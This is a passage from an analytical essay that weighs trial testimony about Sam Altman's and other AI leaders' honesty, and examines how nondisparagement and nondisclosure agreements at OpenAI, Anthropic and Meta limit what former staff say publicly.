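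Murati also wanted Altman back. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. She was the first to sign the staff letter. Toner complained that Murati never told her own team how much she had contributed to the dismissal, and said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow when "she was the wind". Contributing to Altman's dismissal and then supporting his return makes Murati look inconsistent, but her support also makes her allegations more credible, because it gave her less reason to exaggerate his faults. Her interests have changed since then, as she now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

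### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever wrote the directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed these accusations at the trial.

The memo is less independent than its length suggests. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of a sworn deposition from October 2025, in which Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had checked the stories with the people named in them. He had not spoken to Kwon about the safety review, or to two other colleagues whose experiences the memo described. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had thought he knew whether Altman wanted the model to skip the review, but realised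 in hindsight that his knowledge was second-hand. He did not withdraw the accusation, and said he had learned no new facts that changed his view.

Sutskever also testified that he "fully believed" what Murati told him. He was what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector of her account, because he would have repeated it whether or not it was true. On the claims that came from her, his memo adds nothing to her testimony except proof that she was making them in 2023.

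The memo to the board said that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Toner later made a similar claim on a podcast. Gizmodo (2024) reports that Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, called her description untrue and said the firm had only asked Altman to choose between his two jobs. Graham has long admired Altman, but he had first-hand knowledge, so his account deserves more weight than the memo's.

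Sutskever did have some direct experience. He said Altman told him and another research leader, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman may have been lying, or he may have been avoiding conflict by letting each of them hear what he hoped to hear. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever if he had perceived it as lying, Sutskever's own lawyer cut off the questioning.

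His motives are mixed. He had a personal stake in the quarrel with Pachocki, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. But he told the court that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion. If his testimony lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, he would lose about $70 million, so he is unlikely to have testified against Altman for money.

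### Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley

The two outside directors could speak about what Altman told the board. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had spent years withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She gave several examples, which vary a lot in quality.

Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, agreed that nobody had told them, and testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly neutral,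 but her account matches Toner's on this point, and the board's emails could confirm it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular, so Altman may not have thought it worth telling the directors, which would be a failure of candour but not a lie.

PYMNTS lists two more of her examples: that Altman did not disclose his involvement with OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Company filings listed him as the fund's owner, which OpenAI called a temporary arrangement that gave him no financial interest. The filings confirm his role but not what he told the board about it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the release of GPT-4 in India one of the red flags behind the dismissal. Similarly, records could show whether the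 model went through the required review, but establishing whether Altman misled the directors about it would require their memories and meeting notes.

Toner also accused Altman of lying to other directors to force her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She could have learned this only from the directors he spoke to. Sutskever testified that he had discussed her departure with Altman and had at one point supported it. He also thought publishing the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate". So Altman was not alone in wanting her gone, though this does not settle whether he lied to remove her.

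McCauley's testimony was similar but more general. Futurism quotes her as saying that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and that his behaviour had caused repeated crises.

Neither woman runs an AI company, but both lost their board seats after dismissing Altman, which much of the industry considered a disaster, and they look better if he deserved it. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at another motive. Sutskever recalled that on the weekend after the dismissal, the board briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. But by then the directors urgently needed someone to run the company, so their interest in a merger is weak evidence of why they dismissed him.

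Taylor answered Toner's 2024 interview by pointing to a law firm's review, which had found that the dismissal was not about product safety or security. That doesn't address Toner's main complaint. After stepping down in November 2023, she wrote that the board had acted because it could not supervise the company effectively, and that it was not trying to slow OpenAI down (Fortune, 2023).

### How many separate accusations are there?

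While questioning Altman, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to people. The evidence from OpenAI's executives and directors comes from about three separate sources: Murati's dealings with Altman, Sutskever's dealings with him, and what the directors saw at board level. With the illustrative likelihood ratio of 3 for each source, an outsider who began at 20% would reach 87%. But the directors had read the executives' screenshots before they decided, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had strengthened the board's own. Counting only two sources for that reason would give 69%.

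A lawyer who wanted Altman removed chose these witnesses, but the board was small, so nobody had to search through hundreds of colleagues to find critics on it. In November 2023, four of its five members other than Altman, all except Brockman, concluded that he was not candid with them. Sutskever had waited for a favourable board, so the four are not a fair sample of everyone who ever served on it, but they were most of the people to whom Altman owed candour at the time.

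Four of Altman's accusers went on to run rival companies: Musk, Murati, Sutskever and Dario Amodei. OpenAI can fairly say they gain from his disgrace. But senior AI researchers who stop trusting their boss often start a company, so honest accusers could easily end up as rivals. Outsiders can therefore look for complaints made before the rivalry, such as Murati's 2022 criticisms and Sutskever's memo. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes a magazine investigation based on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, who "later left to found their own AI enterprises". Musk's accusations deserve less weight, because he made most of them after founding xAI or while suing OpenAI.

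### Altman's answers and the people who defend him

Altman denies that he is dishonest. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He blamed "misunderstandings" for the conflict with the board and said he "was not trying to deceive" it, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

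That answers a charge of lying but not the board's charge of a lack of candour. Much of the testimony would fit a chief executive who moves fast, dislikes confrontation and treats his board as an afterthought. Murati's allegation about the safety review is harder to explain this way, and an investigator should try to settle it first.

Joshua Achiam, a long-serving OpenAI researcher, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, notes that Achiam owns OpenAI shares worth millions and has sold more than $10 million of them. Achiam may well be right about his own experience. But if Altman did tell different people different things, many of them would still believe he had been honest with them, so Achiam's testimony is only modest evidence against Murati's account.

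Taylor's testimony is more useful because it includes a claim that can be checked. He said that Altman was forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent the board a note listing them before it updated its policy. Taylor joined after Altman's reinstatement, when Altman had strong reason to be careful, so the note is evidence of how Altman behaves under scrutiny. Murati said that other problems continued after Altman's return, including a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear.

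As the trial began, Graham offered a more qualified defence, saying that "Sam is not qualitatively different from other powerful people in SV [Silicon Valley]" (The Ringer, 2026). He may be right, but many people would find that reassuring only if they already trusted those other people. The comparison also raises a fair question about how other leaders' colleagues would describe them under oath.

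### Testimony about other leaders

Most of the testimony about Musk at the same trial concerned faults other than dishonesty. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that former colleagues said he had a hot temper and too little technical knowledge to oversee AI development, whereas the criticism of Altman was about honesty. Altman said he had once thought incredibly highly of Musk and called him a "critical contributor" to OpenAI. Sutskever said he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur but found his push for a controlling stake in OpenAI aggressive, though someone can openly seek control and still be honest.

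One exchange bore on Musk's truthfulness. He testified that he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass" to OpenAI staff, but denied calling anyone a jackass. Achiam, the target of the remark, said it was "not friendly" and that Musk was upset at being challenged. The incident is trivial, but Achiam was there and other people could confirm what happened. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* adds that OpenAI's lawyer produced documents contradicting other parts of Musk's testimony. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) also accused Musk of knowingly making a false claim about its restructuring, but that is an opponent's argument rather than a colleague's testimony.

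Former employees of Meta have testified against the company too. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, told a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that Facebook, as Meta was then called, had misled the public about the harms its own research had found. She had copied thousands of pages of internal documents, so her case didn't depend on memory. Zuckerberg said she had given a false picture of the company, and Facebook said she had never attended a decision-making meeting with its top executives. Her documents are good evidence of what the company knew, but if Facebook was right about the meetings, she could say little first-hand about Zuckerberg's honesty.

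Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had worked with Zuckerberg, told another Senate panel in April 2025 that Meta's executives had lied to Congress, shareholders and staff about their dealings with China. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". She had left the company in 2017 and had just published a book about it, which gave her a motive to attract attention. Several of her former colleagues publicly disputed parts of the book. Meta's statements to Congress about China are on record, so her allegation can at least be checked by comparing them with internal papers from the time.

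Amodei has never faced a trial like Altman's. In his favour, a group of OpenAI colleagues left with him to found Anthropic, and the founders still own the entity that holds its special voting share. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, joined Anthropic in 2024. People who stake their careers on a leader after working closely with him presumably trust him, though Anthropic's founders have also become extremely rich by staying. Against him, Sutskever recalled that at OpenAI Amodei had wanted to run all of research and have Brockman fired, conditions that Sutskever thought unfair. That account describes ambition but doesn't suggest deceit. The private assurances that Moskovitz and Branwen remember come closer to a complaint about honesty, but neither man worked for him.

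There is no comparable body of sworn testimony about Hassabis. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him in 2010, still works there, which is mild evidence in his favour. In an old message that emerged in the Musk trial, Zilis was brainstorming ways to recruit Hassabis and wrote that she thought he was not immoral but "just amoral". She had never worked for him, so her opinion hardly counts as testimony.

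This silence should offer little reassurance. Colleagues usually speak publicly about a leader only after something like a dismissal or a lawsuit forces them to, and those who stay have jobs and shares to protect. Murati wrote down her complaints about Altman in September 2022, but the public did not see them until the trial in 2026. In October 2023, an outsider looking for public accusations of lying from Altman's senior colleagues would have found very little, even though Sutskever had been considering removing him for most of a year.

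### Warnings about the technology

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic after four months, posted that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he gave up his equity to raise the alarm, and that dozens of members of Congress called for action. Coxon also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and planned to testify at a New York City Council hearing in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

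Coxon's warning was about the technology, and he did not say that Amodei had lied to anyone, though some people will take his resignation as evidence against Amodei's honesty. Several current Anthropic employees, including the researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him about the danger, and Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock market listing. If Anthropic's leaders hold the belief that Coxon attributes to people building AI, they have not hidden it. One could reasonably think it reckless to build something that might kill everyone and still think that the people building it have been truthful about the risk.

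Coxon gave up equity, which is evidence that he meant what he said, but whether he was right about the danger depends on arguments and experiments that other researchers can assess. A senior House Democrat told Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong." That was a disagreement about AI, and Amodei's honesty has no bearing on whether it was reasonable. Coxon also spent only four months at a large company, which would have given him little chance to compare what its leaders said in private with what they said in public.

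Some resignations raise questions about both a company's priorities and its leaders' integrity. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he criticized its priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had not received the resources it was promised, which bears on whether OpenAI's leaders keep their word. Coxon's warning would become evidence about honesty if he or a colleague reported that a leader had given Congress a much lower estimate of the danger than the one given to staff. Emails or recordings could then confirm the report.

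## Agreements that stop former staff from speaking

Some former colleagues say nothing about a leader because a contract forbids it. A nondisparagement clause bars a person from criticising a company or its leaders, even truthfully. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) bars a person from revealing specified information, sometimes including the agreement itself. When a company combines a nondisparagement clause with an NDA that covers it, outsiders don't hear the criticism and don't know that a contract prevented it.

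### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept both. Equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay there. It vested over time, and staff assumed that vested equity was theirs to keep, like salary already received. In Vox, the journalist Kelsey Piper published many of the exit papers and showed how OpenAI used that equity to get signatures.

A departing OpenAI employee received a letter stating that anyone with vested units, meaning equity they had already earned, had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. Employees who signed got nothing new in return. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also included a promise not to disparage the company, with no end date, and a promise to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum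 LessWrong, reproduces this wording, along with a clause that made anyone who broke these promises liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer.

The time limit could be much shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

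After one employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would keep his equity but might have no way to sell it.

Most people signed, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in the spring of 2024, did not, even though the equity he risked losing was most of his family's wealth. Piper published her first article on 17 May 2024 and her second, with the leaked documents, on 22 May.

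### What Altman said he knew

Altman apologised the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and that it dated from 2019.

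The documents in Piper's second article made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter containing the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret nondisparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held employees' equity. Under those papers, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero and decide who could sell at a tender offer. When Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

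The signature proves that Altman approved the papers, but not that he read them. Chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers, so he could easily have signed these without knowing about the clauses. A summary from the lawyers, or a message in which he discussed what departing staff had to sign, would be much stronger evidence that his denial was false. Investigators could also ask when Kwon's team told him about the problem. By Kwon's account, the team had already noticed it by 29 April 2024, when OpenAI was still using papers with the old terms.

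Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back vested equity may well be true, since nobody has shown otherwise. But the threat worked without OpenAI having to carry it out. His apology also didn't mention that OpenAI could exclude people from tender offers, which it could have done without taking back any equity. Outsiders therefore have better grounds for calling the apology incomplete than for calling it a lie.

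The agreements also affected what outsiders could learn in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff complained that the board had given no evidence for dismissing Altman. Most of the former employees who might have supplied evidence had promised never to criticise the company, though nobody knows how many of them would have backed the board.

### How far the release went

In a message seen by CNBC (2024), OpenAI told former employees on 23 May 2024 that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, and that it would not enforce the nondisparagement terms. It also promised to drop such terms from its standard exit papers, and said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing them sooner. It made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release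 covered "a majority" of past employees.

Some former staff have guessed that the exception mainly covers the people who left to found Anthropic. If they are right, a contract may limit what Dario Amodei and OpenAI can say about each other in public.

The release also left some restrictions in place and others unclear. Beth Barnes of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, pointed out that her original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal force of a release by email was unclear. Another former employee received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. He felt he could not say publicly that OpenAI had released him until he had asked the company for permission, which it gave. Soon after the release, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements,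 of whom only five had publicly reported their release.

### Anthropic's secret clauses

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign nondisparagement agreements and keep them secret. He based this on private information he could not share. He knew of no threat to vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. It had, however, included nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose that fact, and that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

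The researcher Neel Nanda then confirmed, in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, that he had signed such an agreement when he left Anthropic in 2022, and published its main clauses. They clearly required both sides to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement confidential. Habryka called McCandlish's statement false, though his best guess was that McCandlish had been genuinely confused. When pressed, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement.

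In other ways Nanda's agreement was much milder than OpenAI's. Anthropic paid him cash instead of threatening to take what he already owned, and it paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. Each side promised not to disparage the other, with exceptions for reporting crimes and for whistleblowing that British law protects. Anthropic released him when he asked. He then had little to reveal, and called himself "broadly a fan" of the company while worrying that it was speeding up the race to build more capable AI. He had since joined Google DeepMind, a competitor, so he had no obvious motive to flatter Anthropic.

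The episode is weak evidence about Amodei's honesty, because nothing published shows what he knew about the clauses. It is better evidence about Anthropic's candour, because the company had started removing the terms after the OpenAI scandal but did not announce this until Habryka had made his accusation.

In the version of its scaling policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises that no nondisparagement clause will stop employees or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, or from disclosing that the clause exists. The second promise is very useful to outsiders, who can at least learn who is under a clause. The first covers only safety, so a clause might still stop a former executive from revealing that they had seen a leader mislead investors about revenue. Anthropic can also amend the policy.

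### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former policy director who accused Meta's executives of lying about China, signed a severance agreement with a nondisparagement clause in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on 11 March 2025. Meta took her to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. On 12 March, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to prove she had broken the agreement, and ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company.

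The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was true. Meta called it "false and defamatory" and said the ruling showed that it should never have been published. The order did not bind the publisher, which kept selling the book, and the dispute brought it much publicity. In September 2025 the British politician Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had entered the agreement voluntarily and had not had to pay anything so far.

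If the book was false, Meta could have sued for defamation, and a court would then have examined whether it was true. In arbitration under the contract, the book's truth made no difference. Meta may have chosen arbitration because it feared the facts, but an honest company might well have made the same choice, since arbitration is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit and American defamation law is hard on well-known companies. The case is therefore better evidence of how such clauses work than of Zuckerberg's honesty. A former employee who watched it would have learned that a company may enforce a clause eight years after someone signs it.

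### What happens when the agreements weaken

From 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) used these laws to estimate how much NDAs had been concealing. It analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers, to see whether reviews changed more in industries where NDAs are common after the laws passed.

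The average employer's rating fell by about 6%, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where one of the three economists works. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more under "Pros", and they became less likely to hide details of their identity. Companies that already had low ratings lost the most, which widened the gap between good and bad employers that silence had narrowed.

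A 6% fall is modest, taking an employer from 3.5 stars out of five to about 3.3. But Glassdoor reviewers are anonymous, and the laws protected only those describing unlawful conduct. A lifelong ban on all criticism may suppress much more when it binds named people whom a leader would recognise at once, though nobody has measured that.

Another difficulty, which Sockin and colleagues noted in a working paper, is that the new laws also gave workers stronger protection against retaliation, so some of the extra criticism may have come from that. But the change was not confined to a website, because in an earlier draft they found that work-related complaints to federal agencies rose as well.

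Newspaper coverage changed in the same direction. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared press coverage of companies affected by state laws that weakened NDAs about misconduct with coverage of unaffected companies. The affected companies received significantly more coverage, mainly about legal issues and social responsibility, and its tone became more negative. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the articles, which suggests that investors were learning something new. Coverage increased mostly for companies with large workforces and high media visibility. Frontier AI companies certainly have the visibility, so journalists would probably learn more about them too if fewer former employees were under such agreements.

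### What silence is worth

Suppose 10% of the people who leave a company would publicly criticise an honest leader, and 40% would criticise a dishonest one. Ten people leave, and none publicly criticises the leader. If all ten are free to speak, the chance of this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, with an honest leader and 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, with a dishonest one. Their silence is therefore about 58 times as likely if the leader is honest.

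Now suppose that 90% of leavers are under a clause and never speak. Each leaver then stays silent with probability 0.99 if the leader is honest and 0.96 if the leader is dishonest:

(0.99 / 0.96)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4

The same ten silences are now only 1.4 times as likely if the leader is honest as if the leader is dishonest. Using the odds rule, an outsider who initially saw a 20% chance that the leader was dishonest would lower it to less than 0.5% in the first case and 15% in the second. All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how often former staff would criticise either kind of leader.

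Clauses also change what a single critic is worth:

| Share of leavers under a clause | All ten silent | One critic, nine silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 to 1 for honesty | 10 to 1 for honesty |
| Half | 5.6 to 1 for honesty | 1.2 to 1 for honesty |
| 90% | 1.4 to 1 for honesty | 3 to 1 for dishonesty |

When one former employee accuses a leader and nine others stay silent, their silence is strong evidence in the leader's favour if everyone was free to speak, but very weak evidence if nearly everyone had signed an agreement not to. In the second case, outsiders have to rely mostly on the accusation itself. A company that dismisses a critic as one disgruntled former employee therefore has a good argument only if the others could have spoken.

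A secret clause does extra harm because outsiders who don't know about it use the wrong row of the table. Before May 2024, someone who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI would naturally have found this reassuring.

The silence of people under a clause is still not evidence of guilt. In this example it never makes dishonesty more likely, however many people have signed, and Nanda shows that someone who has signed may have nothing very damaging to say. However, the calculation assumes that clauses bind leavers at random. Severance agreements often go to people the company has dismissed, who are more likely than others to have complaints. If the people most likely to criticise are under a clause, the silence of those free to speak is less reassuring than the first row suggests.

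Some people who sign these agreements may not feel silenced. Barnes recalled assuming that OpenAI's clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions.

### Declarations of being free to speak

Outsiders can reduce the uncertainty by asking former employees to say publicly that no such clause applies to them. Such a declaration is called a canary, after the "warrant canary", a notice in which an internet company states that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the company receives one, it takes the notice down, and readers can infer that a demand has arrived without the company saying so.

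*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* asked former OpenAI staff to make declarations of this kind and listed the results. It did not depend on anyone removing a notice. If Bob and Joe say they are free and Alice says nothing, her silence stands out more.

Suppose six of the ten silent leavers in the example declare that they are free to speak, and each of the other four still has a 90% chance of being bound by a clause. The silences then favour honesty by about 13 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 before. This assumes that people who make declarations are as likely as anyone else to have complaints, which may be wrong, because people on good terms with a company may find it easier to declare themselves free.

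Canaries have other flaws. A missing declaration may not mean that someone is restricted, because many people don't answer such requests when they are busy or dislike public arguments. Others may have received a release that still forbids them to mention the agreement, as the former OpenAI employee did. Declarations also need a date and regular renewal, because someone who is free to speak in June may sign a restrictive settlement in July.

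The legal reasoning is also weaker than for warrant canaries. American law makes it hard for the government to force anyone to say something false, but one reader of the proposal pointed out that a private contract may be able to require speech, and that companies could write future agreements with canaries in mind. A court might refuse to enforce a contract that required a lie, but a former employee would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

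The proposal focused especially on former OpenAI employees who later evaluated AI systems or advised governments. One commenter answered that people in these jobs already avoid criticising individual companies, to avoid seeming partisan, so such an agreement would hardly affect them. Another replied that an undisclosed incentive to stay silent matters most on the rare occasions when they ought to speak. The second argument is stronger. A government can and should ask evaluators about such agreements before appointing them.

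### The employers' case

AI companies have reasonable grounds for some secrecy, because former staff who published training methods or security weaknesses would give competitors valuable work and might put the public at risk. But a company can forbid staff to reveal technical secrets without forbidding them to criticize it. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) argues that other areas of law already protect most of the valuable information, and that confidentiality agreements can restrict employees as much as agreements not to work for a competitor.

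The better argument for nondisparagement clauses is that a dismissed employee may give a one-sided account of what happened, and the employer may be unable to answer without revealing confidential facts about other staff or inviting a lawsuit. The employer offers a few months' pay in exchange for a promise not to disparage it, and the employee can refuse without losing anything they already had. The Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) accepts that people could be free to make such bargains, but finds this harder to defend when the employer has much more power, especially if the clause is a condition of employment.

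That reasoning could justify a limited clause in a severance agreement, but not OpenAI's exit papers, which made people give up equity they had already earned if they wanted to remain free to speak. It also doesn't justify keeping an agreement secret, because a company can keep the amount of a payment confidential and still let the employee say, "I accepted money not to discuss my dismissal."

Limits on NDAs may also do harm. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang) studied more than 50,000 American start-ups from 2014 to 2022 and found that laws weakening NDAs in sexual harassment cases reduced the hiring of women by about 8%. The effect was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated companies, which suggests that some employers avoided hiring people who might complain. This harm is serious, but it arises from harassment law, and it is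 hard to see why letting people speak about AI safety or a leader's honesty would have the same effect.

Other findings are more favourable to the reforms. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that workplace safety improved and employers filled vacancies faster after states limited NDAs. Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) studied California's STAND Act, which restricts secret settlements of harassment and discrimination claims, and found that the dramatic harms predicted by the Act's critics had not appeared.

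Many honest companies use standard nondisparagement clauses because their lawyers put them in the template, so such a clause is almost no evidence about a leader's character. A threat to vested equity is rarer and deserves more weight, provided someone can show the leader knew about it.

### The law in late 2026

No US federal law bans nondisparagement clauses in general, but several rules stop companies from using them for particular purposes. Most of these rules help governments more than the public.

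The most useful federal rule for AI companies is probably the SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011. It forbids actions that impede people from communicating with the SEC about possible securities law violations, including threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied it to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle a case about separation agreements that made employees give up whistleblower rewards.

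In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators, and asked the SEC to investigate. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' rights to give such warnings. The SEC's whistleblower rule covers reports to the agency about lies to investors, which could include false claims about safety, but it does not protect a former employee who tells a newspaper the same thing.

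The Speak Out Act, a federal law of December 2022, goes further but covers only disputes over sexual assault or harassment. It bars courts from enforcing nondisclosure or nondisparagement clauses in those disputes if the person agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. It does not apply to settlements signed afterwards or to complaints about AI safety.

California's limits matter most in practice, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters there. Under the Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, a separation agreement cannot stop an employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, and the employer must allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The act protects public statements as well as reports to officials. But it covers only conduct that the employee has reason to believe is unlawful, which excludes much of what outsiders want to know about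 a leader. Misleading a colleague about a safety review, as Murati says Altman did, may not be illegal. Since January 2026, another California law has barred developers of the most advanced AI from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American workers' right to act together over their working conditions, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement that broadly bans disparagement or disclosure. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2024 without endorsing the board's broader reasoning, and in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had read the ruling broadly. IT Brew's *Sam Altman says he's embarrassed OpenAI threatened ex-employees into signing NDAs* (2024) notes that the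 decision does not apply to supervisors, so it would do little for senior executives such as Murati or Sutskever, the people most likely to know whether a leader lies.

A clause that a court would refuse to enforce can still silence people. One specialist told the Financial Times that very broad nondisparagement clauses are "meant to threaten", and reported never having seen one enforced. Companies do sometimes try to enforce them, as Wynn-Williams's case shows. Few people would spend their savings to find out how a judge would rule, and someone who has promised to keep the agreement secret may hesitate even to ask friends for advice.

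### Pressures that remain without a clause

Ordinary confidentiality agreements can also stop former staff from speaking. Barnes thought they restrained criticism of AI companies more than nondisparagement clauses did, because an employee's best evidence is usually something they saw inside the company. In June 2024, after OpenAI had dropped its nondisparagement clauses, a group of its current and former employees went public with their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how little detail they gave. Other agreements still prevented them from sharing more.

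Unsold shares are another reason for silence. People who still hold shares would lose money if their criticism lowered the company's value. Someone who has sold everything has much less to lose by speaking, and *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have sold US$14 billion worth of shares. OpenAI's former employees also depend on the company for chances to sell while it remains private. In 2024 OpenAI told Vox that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. OpenAI did not promise in that reply to treat its critics equally.

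People also worry about their careers. Only a handful of companies do frontier AI research, and all of them may be unwilling to hire a researcher known for talking to journalists. Barnes also described milder penalties, such as less interest in working together, or trouble for friends who still work at the company. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026, which Nolan examined, may make others more cautious, although OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking out.

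These pressures, like the clauses, make silence weaker evidence of honesty. If fear alone halves the rates of criticism in the earlier example, to 5% for an honest leader and 20% for a dishonest one, silence from ten leavers favours honesty by 5.6 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. Fear may also depend on the leader. If a dishonest leader punishes critics so harshly that only 10% of leavers would speak, the same as under an honest leader whom nobody fears, an outsider can learn nothing from their silence.

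## How companies treat staff who raise concerns

Dismissing someone for speaking up frightens the rest of the staff, and a leader with something to hide has more reason to do it than an honest one. But companies also dismiss critics for ordinary reasons, since someone who worries about AI safety can still mishandle confidential information. An outsider most needs to know how the company would have treated an uncritical employee who had done the same thing.

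### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

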